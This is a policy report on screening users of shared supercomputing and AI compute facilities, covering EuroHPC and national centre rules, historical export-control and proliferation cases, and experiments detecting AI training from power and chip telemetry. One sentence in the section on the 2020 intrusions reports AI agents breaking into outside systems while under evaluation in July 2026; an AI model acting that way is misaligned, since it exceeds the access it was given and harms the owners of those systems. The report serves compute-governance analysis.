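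The Lisbon start-up's request for 1,000 H100s over three months comes to 2.16 million chip-hours, which would just fit within the 2.4 million of a Large Scale award. It would be free, since EuroHPC JU doesn't charge small and medium-sized AI companies for innovation work. A company that used the full award in three months would occupy about 1,100 chips on average. That is above the American limit of 758 for customers with a parent in China, but nothing in the published criteria would prompt a reviewer to ask about the parent.

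EuroHPC JU gives priority to proposals from EU-funded research projects and from companies with certain EU innovation awards, and passes them without further scientific review. Other experts have already judged these projects, but they were deciding whether to give a grant, perhaps before the team knew how much computing it would need.

### Civilian purpose and paying customers

The 2021 regulation requires EuroHPC JU to "focus on civilian applications", a much weaker restriction than CERN's refusal to be involved in military work. Cybersecurity projects are welcome even if they are dual-use. If the EU considers a case essential for its security and defence, EuroHPC JU's executive director must grant direct access at the EU's request, without the usual competition. The participating states can therefore run sensitive work on these machines without showing it to scientific reviewers, but this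 requires a high-level political decision.

The EU's open-science rules normally require users who get free computing time to share what they learn. Small and medium-sized companies doing private innovation work are exempt, so a start-up can train a model on a public machine and keep it secret. By contrast, the Council of the European Union's 2026 amendment allows free time at AI Factories and Gigafactories for projects that develop open frontier models, chosen in an EU-wide competition. These models must be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. Whoever runs the competition will in effect decide which model weights are released beyond recall, and so should assess what a model could do both before awarding computing time and before the model is released.

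Commercial customers can buy up to 20 per cent of the EU's time on each machine at market prices. According to slides from ENCCS (2021), the Swedish competence centre for supercomputing, these purchases go through no peer review, are for civilian applications only, and are closed to countries and persons under an EU embargo. A paying customer thus faces a stricter rule on military use than a scientist does, but, as at an ordinary cloud company, fewer people check whether the customer is telling the truth.

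The cap on sales has kept this gap small. The operator of the Bulgarian supercomputer Discoverer (2024) limits commercial work to 20 per cent of the whole machine. Most of a Gigafactory's capacity, by contrast, will probably go to commercial customers, so the reviews that EuroHPC JU has built up over the years would cover only the smaller part of the site.

### The rules at national centres

EuroHPC JU leaves host centres to run its machines day to day, and national centres also admit users to their own machines. The centres' terms of use determine who gets an account and what happens to people who abuse one.

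#### Sweden

NAISS is Sweden's national organisation for academic supercomputing, with Linköping University as its legal host. Under its terms (NAISS, 2026), the leader of each project is responsible for vetting the identity of everyone who joins it. Users may use the systems only for the approved purpose. They must also follow a separate policy on export restrictions and sanctions, and they may not log in from a sanctioned or export-controlled country, even if they route the connection through a permitted one.

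That last rule depends on where the user is. An Iranian doctoral student, for example, can work from her office in Uppsala but not while visiting her parents in Tehran. A user could hide such a visit by connecting through a computer in Sweden. The rule forbids this, but NAISS would have trouble noticing it. Nationality can also matter, because makers of hardware or software may limit who uses their products, and NAISS passes those limits on to its users.

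NAISS reserves the right to log all use of its services. It keeps general information about users for up to ten years, whereas EGI lets experiments on CERN's grid delete their registration logs after one year. If the Toronto company decided to sell its model two years after training, NAISS should still be able to find out who had been on the project. But NAISS deletes a project's stored files 90 days after the project expires, and by then the users will have copied whatever they want to keep.

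NAISS may also publish each user's name and organisation, with a description of the project and the resources it used. This is more than the short entry on each training run that members of a shared facility might exchange. Swedish academics evidently tolerate this, but a company that competes with other users of the machine may not.

NAISS also has rules for AI agents. A user may let an agent submit jobs if NAISS has authorised this for the project and an identifiable person is responsible for everything the agent does. NAISS forbids hiding the automation.

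#### France

CEA, the French atomic energy commission, runs the computing centre TGCC through its military applications division and relies heavily on users' employers to control access. Its *TGCC User Policy* (2025) allows users to work only on their employer's equipment and connect only through their employer's network. Users declare that network's internet address when they apply for an account, and CEA accepts connections only from that address or through other sites it has authorised.

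An outsider who steals a password would therefore also have to break into the employer's network to use it. The rule doesn't stop two colleagues in the same laboratory from sharing an account, since both connect from the same address. It would also be a nuisance for small companies whose staff work from cafés and trains, and a shared AI facility will want some of these companies as customers.

CEA can record connections and the volume and type of files that users store or exchange. Its administrators can read everything on the machines but have to keep it confidential. If US authorities demand data under the Cloud Act, CEA promises to tell the user and the user's organisation, to start legal action within 14 days, and to hand over no personal data without an enforceable French court decision. These commitments protect users from a foreign government, but they give other member states no right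 to see anything, and a French court could still order disclosure.

#### Germany and the United States

LRZ, a supercomputing centre near Munich, asks about citizenship directly. In its user form, *Compliance with German Export-Control Regulations*, applicants affirm either that they are not citizens of a country under an arms embargo or that their results have no military use of the kind that EU export law controls. They also affirm that they have read the EU's dual-use regulation, including the hundreds of pages of technical lists in its annexes, though few are likely to have done so. LRZ's *Export Control Regulation Declaration* contains a similar certificate for projects with a member from an embargoed country.

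These forms don't detect anything, but they make a person who lies easier to punish and may make an honest one stop and think. They also screen for military work mainly among people of certain nationalities, although a German citizen could just as easily pass results to a foreign army.

In the United States, scientists can apply through the ACCESS programme for time on machines at many computing centres. Like NAISS, ACCESS makes project leaders vouch that each account belongs to the right person. They also have to ensure that no member is under a research-security prohibition from the National Science Foundation or another federal agency. Allocations are for open research that users intend to publish and for some teaching, and users may not compute for financial gain. Everyone has to accept the rules again every twelve months.

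| | Who checks identity | What decides eligibility | Forbidden use | Records | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC JU, EU's share | The host centre | The country where the user lives or is established | Military work, in principle, with exceptions for security and defence | Hours used, with a yearly audit | Those of the host centre |
| NAISS | The project leader | Approved project and affiliation, sometimes nationality | Anything outside the approved purpose, including cryptocurrency mining | All use and access | From a reprimand to permanent exclusion, with a report to the employer where relevant |
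| TGCC | CEA, using the employer's network as a further check | Approved purpose and the employer's declared network | Anything outside the approved purpose, including all personal use | Connections, volume and type of files | Exclusion |
| ACCESS | The project leader | Approved project and no federal research-security prohibition | Work for profit or outside the approved project | Registration and use | Loss of access |

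NAISS and ACCESS also report illegal activity to the authorities. None of the four traces the owners of a company that applies, and only EuroHPC JU is required to give its members a regular account of use. Each host centre must send the Governing Board an audit report and data on the use of access time by 31 January every year. A government could use these to check whether it got the hours it paid for, but not whether a team did what it had promised.

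### Why reviewers judge purpose better than a cloud company

A cloud company checks that a customer exists and can pay, but it has little reason to ask whether the customer needs 1,000 chips, because it earns more when customers rent more than they need. EuroHPC JU's reviewers have less computing time to award than applicants request, so they look for reasons to refuse. IT4Innovations advises applicants to justify their requests with scientific milestones and explain why a smaller award wouldn't be enough. An expert panel would probably notice if the Lisbon start-up asked for far more compute than its legal-documents model needed.

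Applicants for large awards also have to show that their software works. EuroHPC JU advises them to run scalability tests on the machine they hope to use, and has a special type of small award for this. These tests measure how much faster a program runs as it uses more nodes. A false application would therefore need a working program as well as a plausible text. A dishonest team could still submit a real program for a harmless project and later run something else, but that takes more expertise than inventing a purpose on a cloud company's order form.

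All of this helps to establish whether the stated purpose is real, but it is less help in deciding whether that purpose is dangerous. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) lists three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. The call focuses on "ethical Artificial Intelligence", but a protein-design project could score very well on all three criteria whether it produced medicines or toxins. A biologist on the panel might raise the alarm, and is more likely to than a cloud company's sales department. A facility that relied on this kind of review should add a separate question about misuse and name somebody who has to answer it.

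Competition also lets a panel refuse an application without accusing anyone. In its 24th call, PRACE received 62 eligible proposals and accepted 31. When half of the proposals fail, reviewers can give a low rank to one that raises security concerns and never state the real reason. This avoids a diplomatic quarrel, but it makes the records nearly useless as evidence on screening, because security refusals can't be distinguished from refusals for poor science. It also works only while demand exceeds supply, since a Gigafactory with idle chips would have to say openly why it was turning a customer away.

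The other published figures are less informative. Wood and EuroHPC JU count awards and hours but not refusals. The terms of NAISS, CEA and ACCESS describe penalties but not how many users have received them. So nobody can calculate from these documents how many suspicious applicants the centres caught or how many harmless ones they deterred.

PRACE's call also shows that checking a project leader's country reveals little about where the results go. The leaders of the winning projects came from 13 countries, but their teams included people in the United States and China.

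### Where peer review fails

#### Slow decisions

IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* lists two deadlines a year for Regular awards and two for Extreme Scale. A team that misses the September deadline for a Regular award waits almost seven months for the next one, at the end of March. The decision can take four more months, so nearly eleven months may pass between the missed deadline and the team's first job. EuroHPC JU seems to keep roughly to its timetable. It posted the approval of a round of Regular awards on 27 July 2026, about four months after the March deadline. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* also lists the approval of an Extreme Scale round on 17 November. If that round closed on 4 May, as seems likely, the applicants waited six and a half months.

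Climate scientists can plan around this wait, but AI companies mostly can't, because a competitor may release a better model in the meantime. If a shared AI facility reviewed every large run the way EuroHPC JU reviews Extreme Scale projects, it would lose most of its commercial customers to private clouds and could no longer see what those customers were training.

The two-week review for Large Scale awards is a better template. Two weeks is enough time for an ownership check and for one or two specialists to read a short description of what the AI model is for. The facility could then reserve the slow review for training runs above a reporting threshold.

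#### Changes of purpose

Reviewers assess a project's plan, but research rarely goes as planned. Regular awards last a year, and the final report is due within three months of the end, so a team that changed direction in the first week might not have to report it for almost 15 months. NAISS can ask for a report at any time, and LRZ requires users to report relevant changes without delay, but both still rely on users to disclose the changes.

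The rules can even encourage projects to depart from their plans. NAISS may take back hours that a project hasn't used by certain dates, which is sensible on a crowded machine but gives a team whose data arrive late a reason to run something else before it loses the hours. Most of these substitutes will be harmless, but they make it harder to treat every departure from a plan as a warning sign.

A user can also combine several approvals. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 140 Fast Lane awards, far too many to hide, but only three Large Scale awards of the maximum size. If three companies each proposed a sensible part of a larger model, the reviewers might approve all three without seeing that the parts belonged together. A project number that follows the weights from job to job would help here, as it would with reporting thresholds.

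#### Shared accounts

Reviewing an applicant doesn't help if somebody else uses the account. EuroHPC JU's experts review a principal investigator and a plan. Under the terms of NAISS and ACCESS, a principal investigator can later add people whom no reviewer has considered. A professor who urgently needs a programmer isn't a disinterested judge of the programmer's background, and probably doesn't know how to check a sanctions list. CERN is more careful, since its Users' Office and the experiment both verify a newcomer's affiliation.

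NAISS, CEA and ACCESS all forbid users from sharing their credentials. People share them anyway when a colleague's application is late, and the log then shows the wrong name. A facility could require a physical security key for each person and let only its own staff add new members to large projects. This would add a few days per person, which is short compared with a review of several months. It would also make it harder to break in with stolen logins, as intruders did at several European supercomputers in 2020.

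## Case reports of access refused, abused or diverted

Computing centres publish their terms of use but seldom report what happened when somebody broke them. The best-documented cases appear in newspapers, parliamentary debates and declassified files. Many concern technology older than AI chips, but the officials and scientists involved were already arguing about whether to judge users by nationality or purpose, and who should do the checking.

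### Soviet-bloc scientists at American universities, 1985

In the mid-1980s only American and Japanese companies made supercomputers. The two governments agreed to sell them abroad only if the buyers kept out citizens of the Soviet bloc and China. The United States had no such rule at home. In *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified U.S. State Department papers, officials noted that scientists from these countries had been allowed hundreds of hours on American supercomputers. "Some contend", they wrote, that this was more than enough time for work of military importance, but that claim does not show that anyone did such work.

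The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, was then setting up supercomputer centres at four universities. It put a clause in their contracts that barred citizens of China and the Warsaw Pact countries. The universities refused to sign, according to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*. They argued that nothing classified would run on the machines, and lawyers pointed out that private firms were leasing time on similar computers to anyone who could pay. NSF replaced the clause with a promise to follow whatever policy the government adopted. Two of the universities objected to that too, and NSF dropped it for them.

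The Defense Department wanted to keep Soviet-bloc scholars away from virtually all American supercomputers, as Sanger (1985), in *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers*, reported. State Department officials considered three policies:

- refuse access altogether, mainly by refusing or restricting visas
- refuse access but let the government grant exceptions
- allow "indirect access", with the centres' staff checking each foreign scientist's program

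The Americans expected monitoring to deter most misuse, but they still proposed a complete ban to the universities, partly for diplomatic reasons. Japan had already turned down three dozen visa applications under the joint policy, and the United States could hardly ask other countries to keep out people it was admitting itself.

NSF's director, Erich Bloch, proposed an alternative in September 1985. The centres would meter each user's time and give lists of users to the intelligence agencies, and scientific reviewers would approve most projects. Bloch thought break-ins unlikely and was more concerned about "abuse of authorized access", according to Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*. One of his officials, John Connolly, ran the names of 700 principal investigators through State Department computers and found two (0.3 per cent) whom a ban would exclude,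 both Czech citizens. But Connolly checked only project leaders, and the Defense Department was also worried about students and visiting scholars, who would usually compute under somebody else's grant.

The government had still not decided in December 1985. By then the American Physical Society had called for resistance to any government attempt to dictate who could use unclassified academic facilities.

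Bloch's measures resemble what shared supercomputing centres do today. They are good at detecting a user who takes far more time than the project needs, but not at detecting a short job with a dangerous purpose. The dispute shows that an operator may refuse to enforce a rule it considers improper, even when its funder writes the rule into the contract. A member state of a shared facility would have the same difficulty as the American diplomats if it demanded strict screening from its partners but admitted anyone to its own share of the machine.

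### The weather computer sold to India

India wanted to buy a US supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours instead of more than 150, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, published in December 1986. American officials feared that India would use it for weapons or let the Soviet Union, its main arms supplier, learn from it. They had wanted Americans to operate the computer and inspectors to visit unannounced. India objected that these demands infringed its sovereignty, and the Americans reportedly dropped both.

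In October 1987 the United States approved the sale of a single-processor Cray XMP-14 to India, which had asked for the two-processor XMP-24 (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). An Indian minister told the upper house of parliament that the two models contained the same technology and identical processors (Rajya Sabha, 1987). The United States had therefore limited the amount of computing power India got, but not the type of technology. The machine went into service in New Delhi on 25 March 1989, according to NCMRWF, the weather centre that used it. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reported that it remained under direct American security until 1994, so the United States seems to have kept more control than the 1986 talks suggested.

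Aeronautical engineers later asked to use the machine for "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and were refused. The Times of India reported this in May 1992 as an example of American high-handedness. Cray's managers cited the same report as evidence that the safeguards worked (Auerbach, 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*). This is a rare documented case of users being refused a shared machine because of their purpose. But the engineers had apparently been open about what they wanted to calculate, so the refusal doesn't show whether the safeguards would have caught somebody who described missile airflow calculations as weather research.

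#### The second Cray

The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore had ordered another Cray supercomputer for $10 million. American officials argued for two years about how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons and missiles, and India withdrew from the purchase in December 1992. By then nobody else wanted the machine, and Cray was using it to test spare parts.

Meanwhile India had spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. The latest model cost $350,000 and was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, though far less powerful than Cray's best. Two Russian research institutes were among the buyers. Martin and Raghuram reported that India's atomic research centre and a defence research body also developed their own machines after the Americans had barred the use of the Cray for nuclear and space research.

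Gary Milhollin, who ran a group opposed to nuclear proliferation, thought the Param vindicated the American policy. He told Auerbach that a man's ability to make his own pistol was no reason to sell him an assault rifle. Lisa Kjaer of Cray replied that the government had created a competitor. Both may be right. The delay denied India the best hardware for some years, but it also left the United States with no say over what India ran on its own machines, though India might have built them anyway.

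#### The standard safeguards

The American government later required foreign buyers of powerful computers in many countries to sign a security safeguard plan. The standard version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, is close to what members of a shared AI facility might want from its operator. The buyer:

- uses the computer only for approved activities, which exclude weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them
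- has security staff who approve each user, inspect programs where necessary and remove any that break the licence conditions
- keeps usage logs for at least two years
- allows no remote access without American permission
- lets American inspectors visit at short notice, read the logs and analyse any software run on the machine

Most commercial buyers only had to certify that they would follow the rules. In August 2026, a copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile still included the requirement that high-performance computers going to certain countries have safeguard plans.

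A facility whose users live in a dozen countries cannot sensibly ban remote access, which makes inspecting programs much more important. American officials argued over this in the 1990s, when Cray wanted to sell a machine for an open Israeli university network. One opponent thought that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. Cray believed that a weapons designer would not want to expose secret data and software on an open network.

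The Energy Department eventually supported the sale of the Cray but opposed some smaller machines for Israel. It reasoned that scientists who wanted to work on a bomb were less likely to be caught if they used a small computer of their own. This is an argument for shared facilities, provided someone monitors the shared machine.

### Limits that ordinary computers overtook

The American government used a computer's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide whether it needed an export licence, and had to keep raising the limit. The table follows *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), written for the US Congress. Its limits from 1996 onwards apply to countries such as China, India and Russia.

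| Year | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military buyers) |
| 1999, announced | 12,300 MTOPS (6,500 for military buyers) |
| 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit rose by a factor of 974 in ten years, doubling about once a year. The government had little choice, because most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many would have needed a licence under the 1996 civilian limit. An H100 performs about 5,000 times as many operations per second as the 2002 limit allowed, though at lower precision.

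A buyer could get round even an up-to-date limit on single machines by linking several together. According to *Export Controls* (2000), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts when the limit was 28,000. GAO called the control system "ineffective" for this reason. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters but that running one was harder than building it, so getting round the limit this way still took extra labour.

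GAO also criticised the government for raising the limits without properly examining what foreign armies could do with the faster machines. It again asked for a more thorough analysis in *Export Controls* (2002), after the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS that year. According to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), the countries that coordinate such controls adopted a new measure of computing speed in December 2005, and the Commerce Department was changing the limits under that measure in 2016.

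Raising an export-control limit can also remove safeguards that still matter. In October 1995, experts from five American agencies voted against selling a 2,625-MTOPS Cray supercomputer to Israel's defence ministry because the machine was going to a secret site. After the limit rose to 7,000 MTOPS, the sale no longer required a security plan and went through, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

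A shared AI facility would face the same problem with any limit stated in chips or operations. If all member states had to agree to each change, and the performance of ordinary hardware doubled every year, the limit would be obsolete before they finished negotiating. A technical committee could change the limit faster, but it should first check which other duties depend on that limit. Otherwise it might abolish an inspection when it only meant to reduce paperwork.

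#### Computers at weapons laboratories

After the United States had refused several exports for nuclear purposes, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at Sarov, where it does nuclear weapons research. The United States wanted the computers back, but after two years of negotiations Russia moved them to a new commercial computing centre, also in Sarov, which opened in October 1999.

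In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha without a licence. The computer went back to the United States that November. China allowed no American checks on exported computers until 1998. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were backlogged, though some of the computers awaiting inspection were no longer fast enough to fall under export controls.

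Chips that have physically moved can thus sometimes be recovered, but recovery depends on the other government's cooperation and doesn't undo the calculations already made. The Changsha case is also relevant to a shared facility because a distributor sold the machine, so the manufacturer could have screened its own customers perfectly and still not known who would end up with it.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

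Urenco uses gas centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany began the collaboration under the Treaty of Almelo in 1970. Centrifuges can also produce material for bombs, so the three governments agreed that citizens of other countries could see confidential information only with the approval of their joint committee. In December 1979 Norman Lamont, then a junior energy minister, told the British parliament that nobody had asked the committee about Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist whom a Dutch subcontractor had hired in 1972 (Hansard, 1979).

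*Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, gives two versions of Khan's security clearance. In one, he was cleared only for "restricted" documents and saw secret ones because of a misunderstanding. In the other, the Dutch had cleared him for secret work without informing the joint committee. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge and could take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. People also saw him in the production area with a writing pad. The Dutch removed him from centrifuge work in 1975 after concerns arose, and he returned to Pakistan that year. He then wrote to Urenco's staff and contractors to ask for more information.

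A secret Dutch investigation concluded that A.Q. Khan had been able to gather all his employer's centrifuge knowledge, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005). The Dutch government sent an adapted version to its parliament in 1980 but did not publish the original until December 2005 (Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005)). Khan had already admitted in 2004 that he had sold enrichment technology to other countries (Breivik and Toft, *The A.Q. Khan network* (2007)).

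#### Why vetting failed

The British file contains no sign that Khan meant to steal anything when he started in 1972. India's test of a nuclear explosive in 1974 may have changed his mind, but nobody reviewed his access afterwards. Officials may not have regarded Pakistan as a proliferation risk at the time. They assumed that a person with a security clearance could see nuclear technology, although the vetting had not been designed to prevent proliferation. This is one government's view, and it may need correcting in light of other archives.

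An AI facility could make the same mistake by treating a background check as permission to see everything. Somebody who repairs storage systems or translates manuals doesn't need access to the weights of every model on the site, however trustworthy they seem. The facility should also review who has access after a war, a coup or a weapons test, since an employee's loyalties may change without anything new appearing in their personnel file.

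#### Four years of silence

The Dutch did not tell their partners about the breach when they removed Khan from the project. Britain asked for a full report only in April 1979, after allegations had appeared in the press, and received it in October. Lamont said he had no satisfactory explanation for the delay.

The delay mattered because Pakistan was meanwhile buying parts in Europe, including 6,200 steel tubes and inverters, which control the electricity supply to centrifuges. Inverters are also used in ordinary industry, and Britain did not begin to control their export until November 1978. Tam Dalyell, the member of parliament who had called the debate, suggested that Britain would have understood the inverter orders sooner if it had known about Khan, which is plausible but impossible to test.

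The joint committee reviewed the security rules in September 1979 and found them "in principle adequate". This was reasonable, since the rules would have required the committee's approval for Khan and a report of the breach. But the treaty left each country to apply them, and the Dutch had not done so. The three governments then agreed that their security authorities would report regularly to the committee on how they applied the rules.

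A facility shared by many countries would need such reports from the start, covering contractors as well as its own staff. It should also set a deadline for telling every member about a breach, because a host state will be tempted to investigate quietly first when the breach is embarrassing and may turn out to be harmless. Urenco's partners waited four years to be told, but a deadline of days would make more sense for stolen model weights.

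### Stolen logins at European supercomputers, May 2020

On 11 May 2020 the University of Edinburgh reported an intrusion into ARCHER, a supercomputer whose uses then included coronavirus research. The university shut the machine down and reset users' passwords. Operators of about a dozen machines in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and Spain then reported similar intrusions. According to Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks*, the affected systems included those at LRZ near Munich and at the research centre in Jülich, which now hosts JUPITER.

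Intruders used credentials stolen from members of academic institutions to mine the cryptocurrency Monero on European supercomputers, according to INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020). The credentials reportedly came from universities in China and Poland (SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020)). EGI's incident-response team warned that the attacker was moving from one centre to the next.

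The intruders in these cases used accounts that the centres had given to real scientists with real projects, so better screening of applicants would not have prevented the intrusions. LRZ asks applicants about their citizenship, but an intruder with a stolen login doesn't have to apply. Shared access increases the risk, because a researcher with accounts at several centres can unwittingly give an intruder a way into all of them, and each centre depends on the security of universities that it doesn't control.

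The centres did warn one another, though partly by luck. James Davenport, who helped to manage the response at the University of Bath, reconstructed the first hours in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers*. The manager of Bath's supercomputer, who was on paternity leave, forwarded a warning from a national mailing list at 23.23 on 11 May. He was on the list only because of his work with a different machine. A federation of AI sites would need a duty officer at each site who can suspend accounts at night, and a list of those officers that doesn't depend on who has worked with whom.

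Cryptocurrency mining wastes computing time and electricity, but the centres could stop it by shutting down. If the intruders had wanted model weights, a shutdown would have helped only if it came before they finished copying. Screening people also does not address the risk of break-ins by AI agents, such as those that broke into outside systems in July 2026 while under evaluation.

### Chinese companies and overseas data centres, 2023 to 2026

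In the most recent cases, users could rent computing instead of stealing a login. Since November 2023, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia. But until the American rule of November 2026, a subsidiary that couldn't get such a licence could rent the same chips from a data centre with different owners, without appearing as the buyer.

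Some exporters may have thought that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also freed them from the 2023 requirement. On 31 May 2026, a year after that decision, the government confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). The law firm advised companies to review their past transactions. Some shipments to overseas subsidiaries may therefore have been honest mistakes, and counting them all as deliberate evasion would exaggerate the problem.

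The best-known case is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. American investigators suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Renting out the chips in Malaysia could be legal at the time, but moving them to China required a licence. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers exported through its territory to Malaysia.

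The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents checked the company's sites with the Singaporean police. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a quarrel with China. That month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, a Chinese businesswoman.

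The Associated Press doesn't say how many chips were involved, so its report doesn't show whether the suspected diversion would have been enough to train a frontier model. The supplier stopped the sales, despite its commercial interest in them, more than a year before the cabinet quarrel over restrictions became public. Governments that share a facility might have diplomatic reasons to postpone refusing a customer, so the operator should be able to suspend that customer as soon as it has serious evidence, without waiting for the governments to agree.

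An operator can also check every day whether its machines are still in the building and which account is using them, whereas a chip exporter may lose track of its hardware once it passes through a chain of distributors. This helps only if the operator knows who is behind each account. A reseller like Megaspeed, with its headquarters in Singapore, could have looked like an acceptable customer on paper while companies elsewhere used most of the computing.

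### Cases that never become public

All these cases became public because somebody discovered a breach or objected to a decision. The refusal in New Delhi is known because it angered the Indian press. If a missile engineer had got time on the machine by posing as a meteorologist, he and the staff who admitted him would have had every reason to keep quiet. The 2020 intruders put a heavy load on machines that other people were waiting to use, so they were likely to be discovered. Somebody who ran one small job under a colleague's name might never have been noticed.

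Successful controls are also hard to see. A would-be abuser who reads the rules and decides not to apply leaves no record, and a centre that turns away a suspicious applicant will seldom announce it. Connolly's search in 1985 at least had a total, two names out of 700, but he was counting citizenships, not misuse. A facility's designers can learn from these cases how screening fails, but not how often. A decade without scandals would not prove that a control works either.

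## Experiments in recognising what a job is doing

Experiments can provide the error rates that case reports lack, because researchers start the jobs themselves and can count both misses and false alarms. Several groups have tested whether software can recognise a job from traces such as its power use, without anyone reading the user's code or data.

### What an operator can see from outside

According to Ansari, cloud companies already record the type of chip, how the chips are linked, their power draw and the network traffic, in addition to the chips and hours on each customer's bill. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that every recent Nvidia chip provides, such as temperature, clock speed and memory in use. Collecting them once a second doesn't measurably slow the user's job.

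Research centres collect such data across whole machines. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and Bhatele (2025) studied Perlmutter, an American supercomputer, and found that memory speed rather than processor speed limited 81 per cent of jobs. Of the jobs that requested chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, 55 per cent never used more than half of it. Requesting more memory than a job needs is therefore normal, so it is a poor sign of bad intentions.

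Operators usually know much less about the software. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators generally have only the names of the job and the program file, and users can change both. A program written in Python, as most AI training code is, shows up only as "python".

### The MIT Supercloud challenge

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues published recordings of jobs on a university cluster and invited others to identify the jobs. They had run 26 well-known neural networks and labelled 3,430 jobs by hand with the network each one used. Each recording contained about a minute of readings from seven sensors on a chip, including its power draw, temperature and memory use.

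Their best method reduced each recording to 28 numbers describing how the seven readings varied together. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then identified the right network in 93 per cent of the test recordings taken from the middle of a job. For the first minute of a job, the best result was 83 per cent, perhaps because different programs load their data in similar ways.

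The 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 chip recordings, since many jobs used several chips. If recordings from one job ended up in both the training and the test data, the test was easier than recognising a new job. Every labelled job was a neural network, so the results don't show whether software can tell an AI job from a weather forecast.

### Telling training from other work

Rahman and Tajdari tested that more directly in 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. The chips trained an AI model in 867 of the runs and ran a finished one (inference) in 352. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. A random forest classified each 30-second stretch of readings as training or not. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the non-training stretches. It also recognised more than 99 per cent of ordinary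 work on chip types that were missing from its training data.

Energy use is one reason why it is possible to recognise what a job is doing. To train a model, a chip first computes an output and then works backwards to find how each weight should change. The second step takes about twice as much computation as the first, so training needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text.

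In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured power from outside the chip by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and taking ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for previously unseen language models.

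The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise. Power draw falls briefly during this step, probably because memory speed limits it. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update. A very large run may update its weights less often, so an observer might need more than five seconds to see one.

#### One meter for a whole building

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied a meter on the power supply to an entire facility. In most large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. This rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so Kimpson and colleagues tracked it with a method from sonar for following a drifting signal.

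The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Two meter readings a second would be enough. But all the data came from a simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues had not checked how it simulated inference against real measurements. The 96 per cent is therefore a prediction of how well such a meter might work.

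A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per period means about three false alarms a day from one meter. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from a whole day and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. A real building could produce more false alarms because some ordinary work has a rhythm similar to training, such as inference in large batches and non-AI programs that repeat the same cycle.

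Many customers of a shared AI facility will be training models with permission, and the rhythms of their runs would all appear on the same meter. The detector can't match a rhythm to a particular run or determine how large the run is, so a facility meter is better suited to a site that has promised not to train at all.

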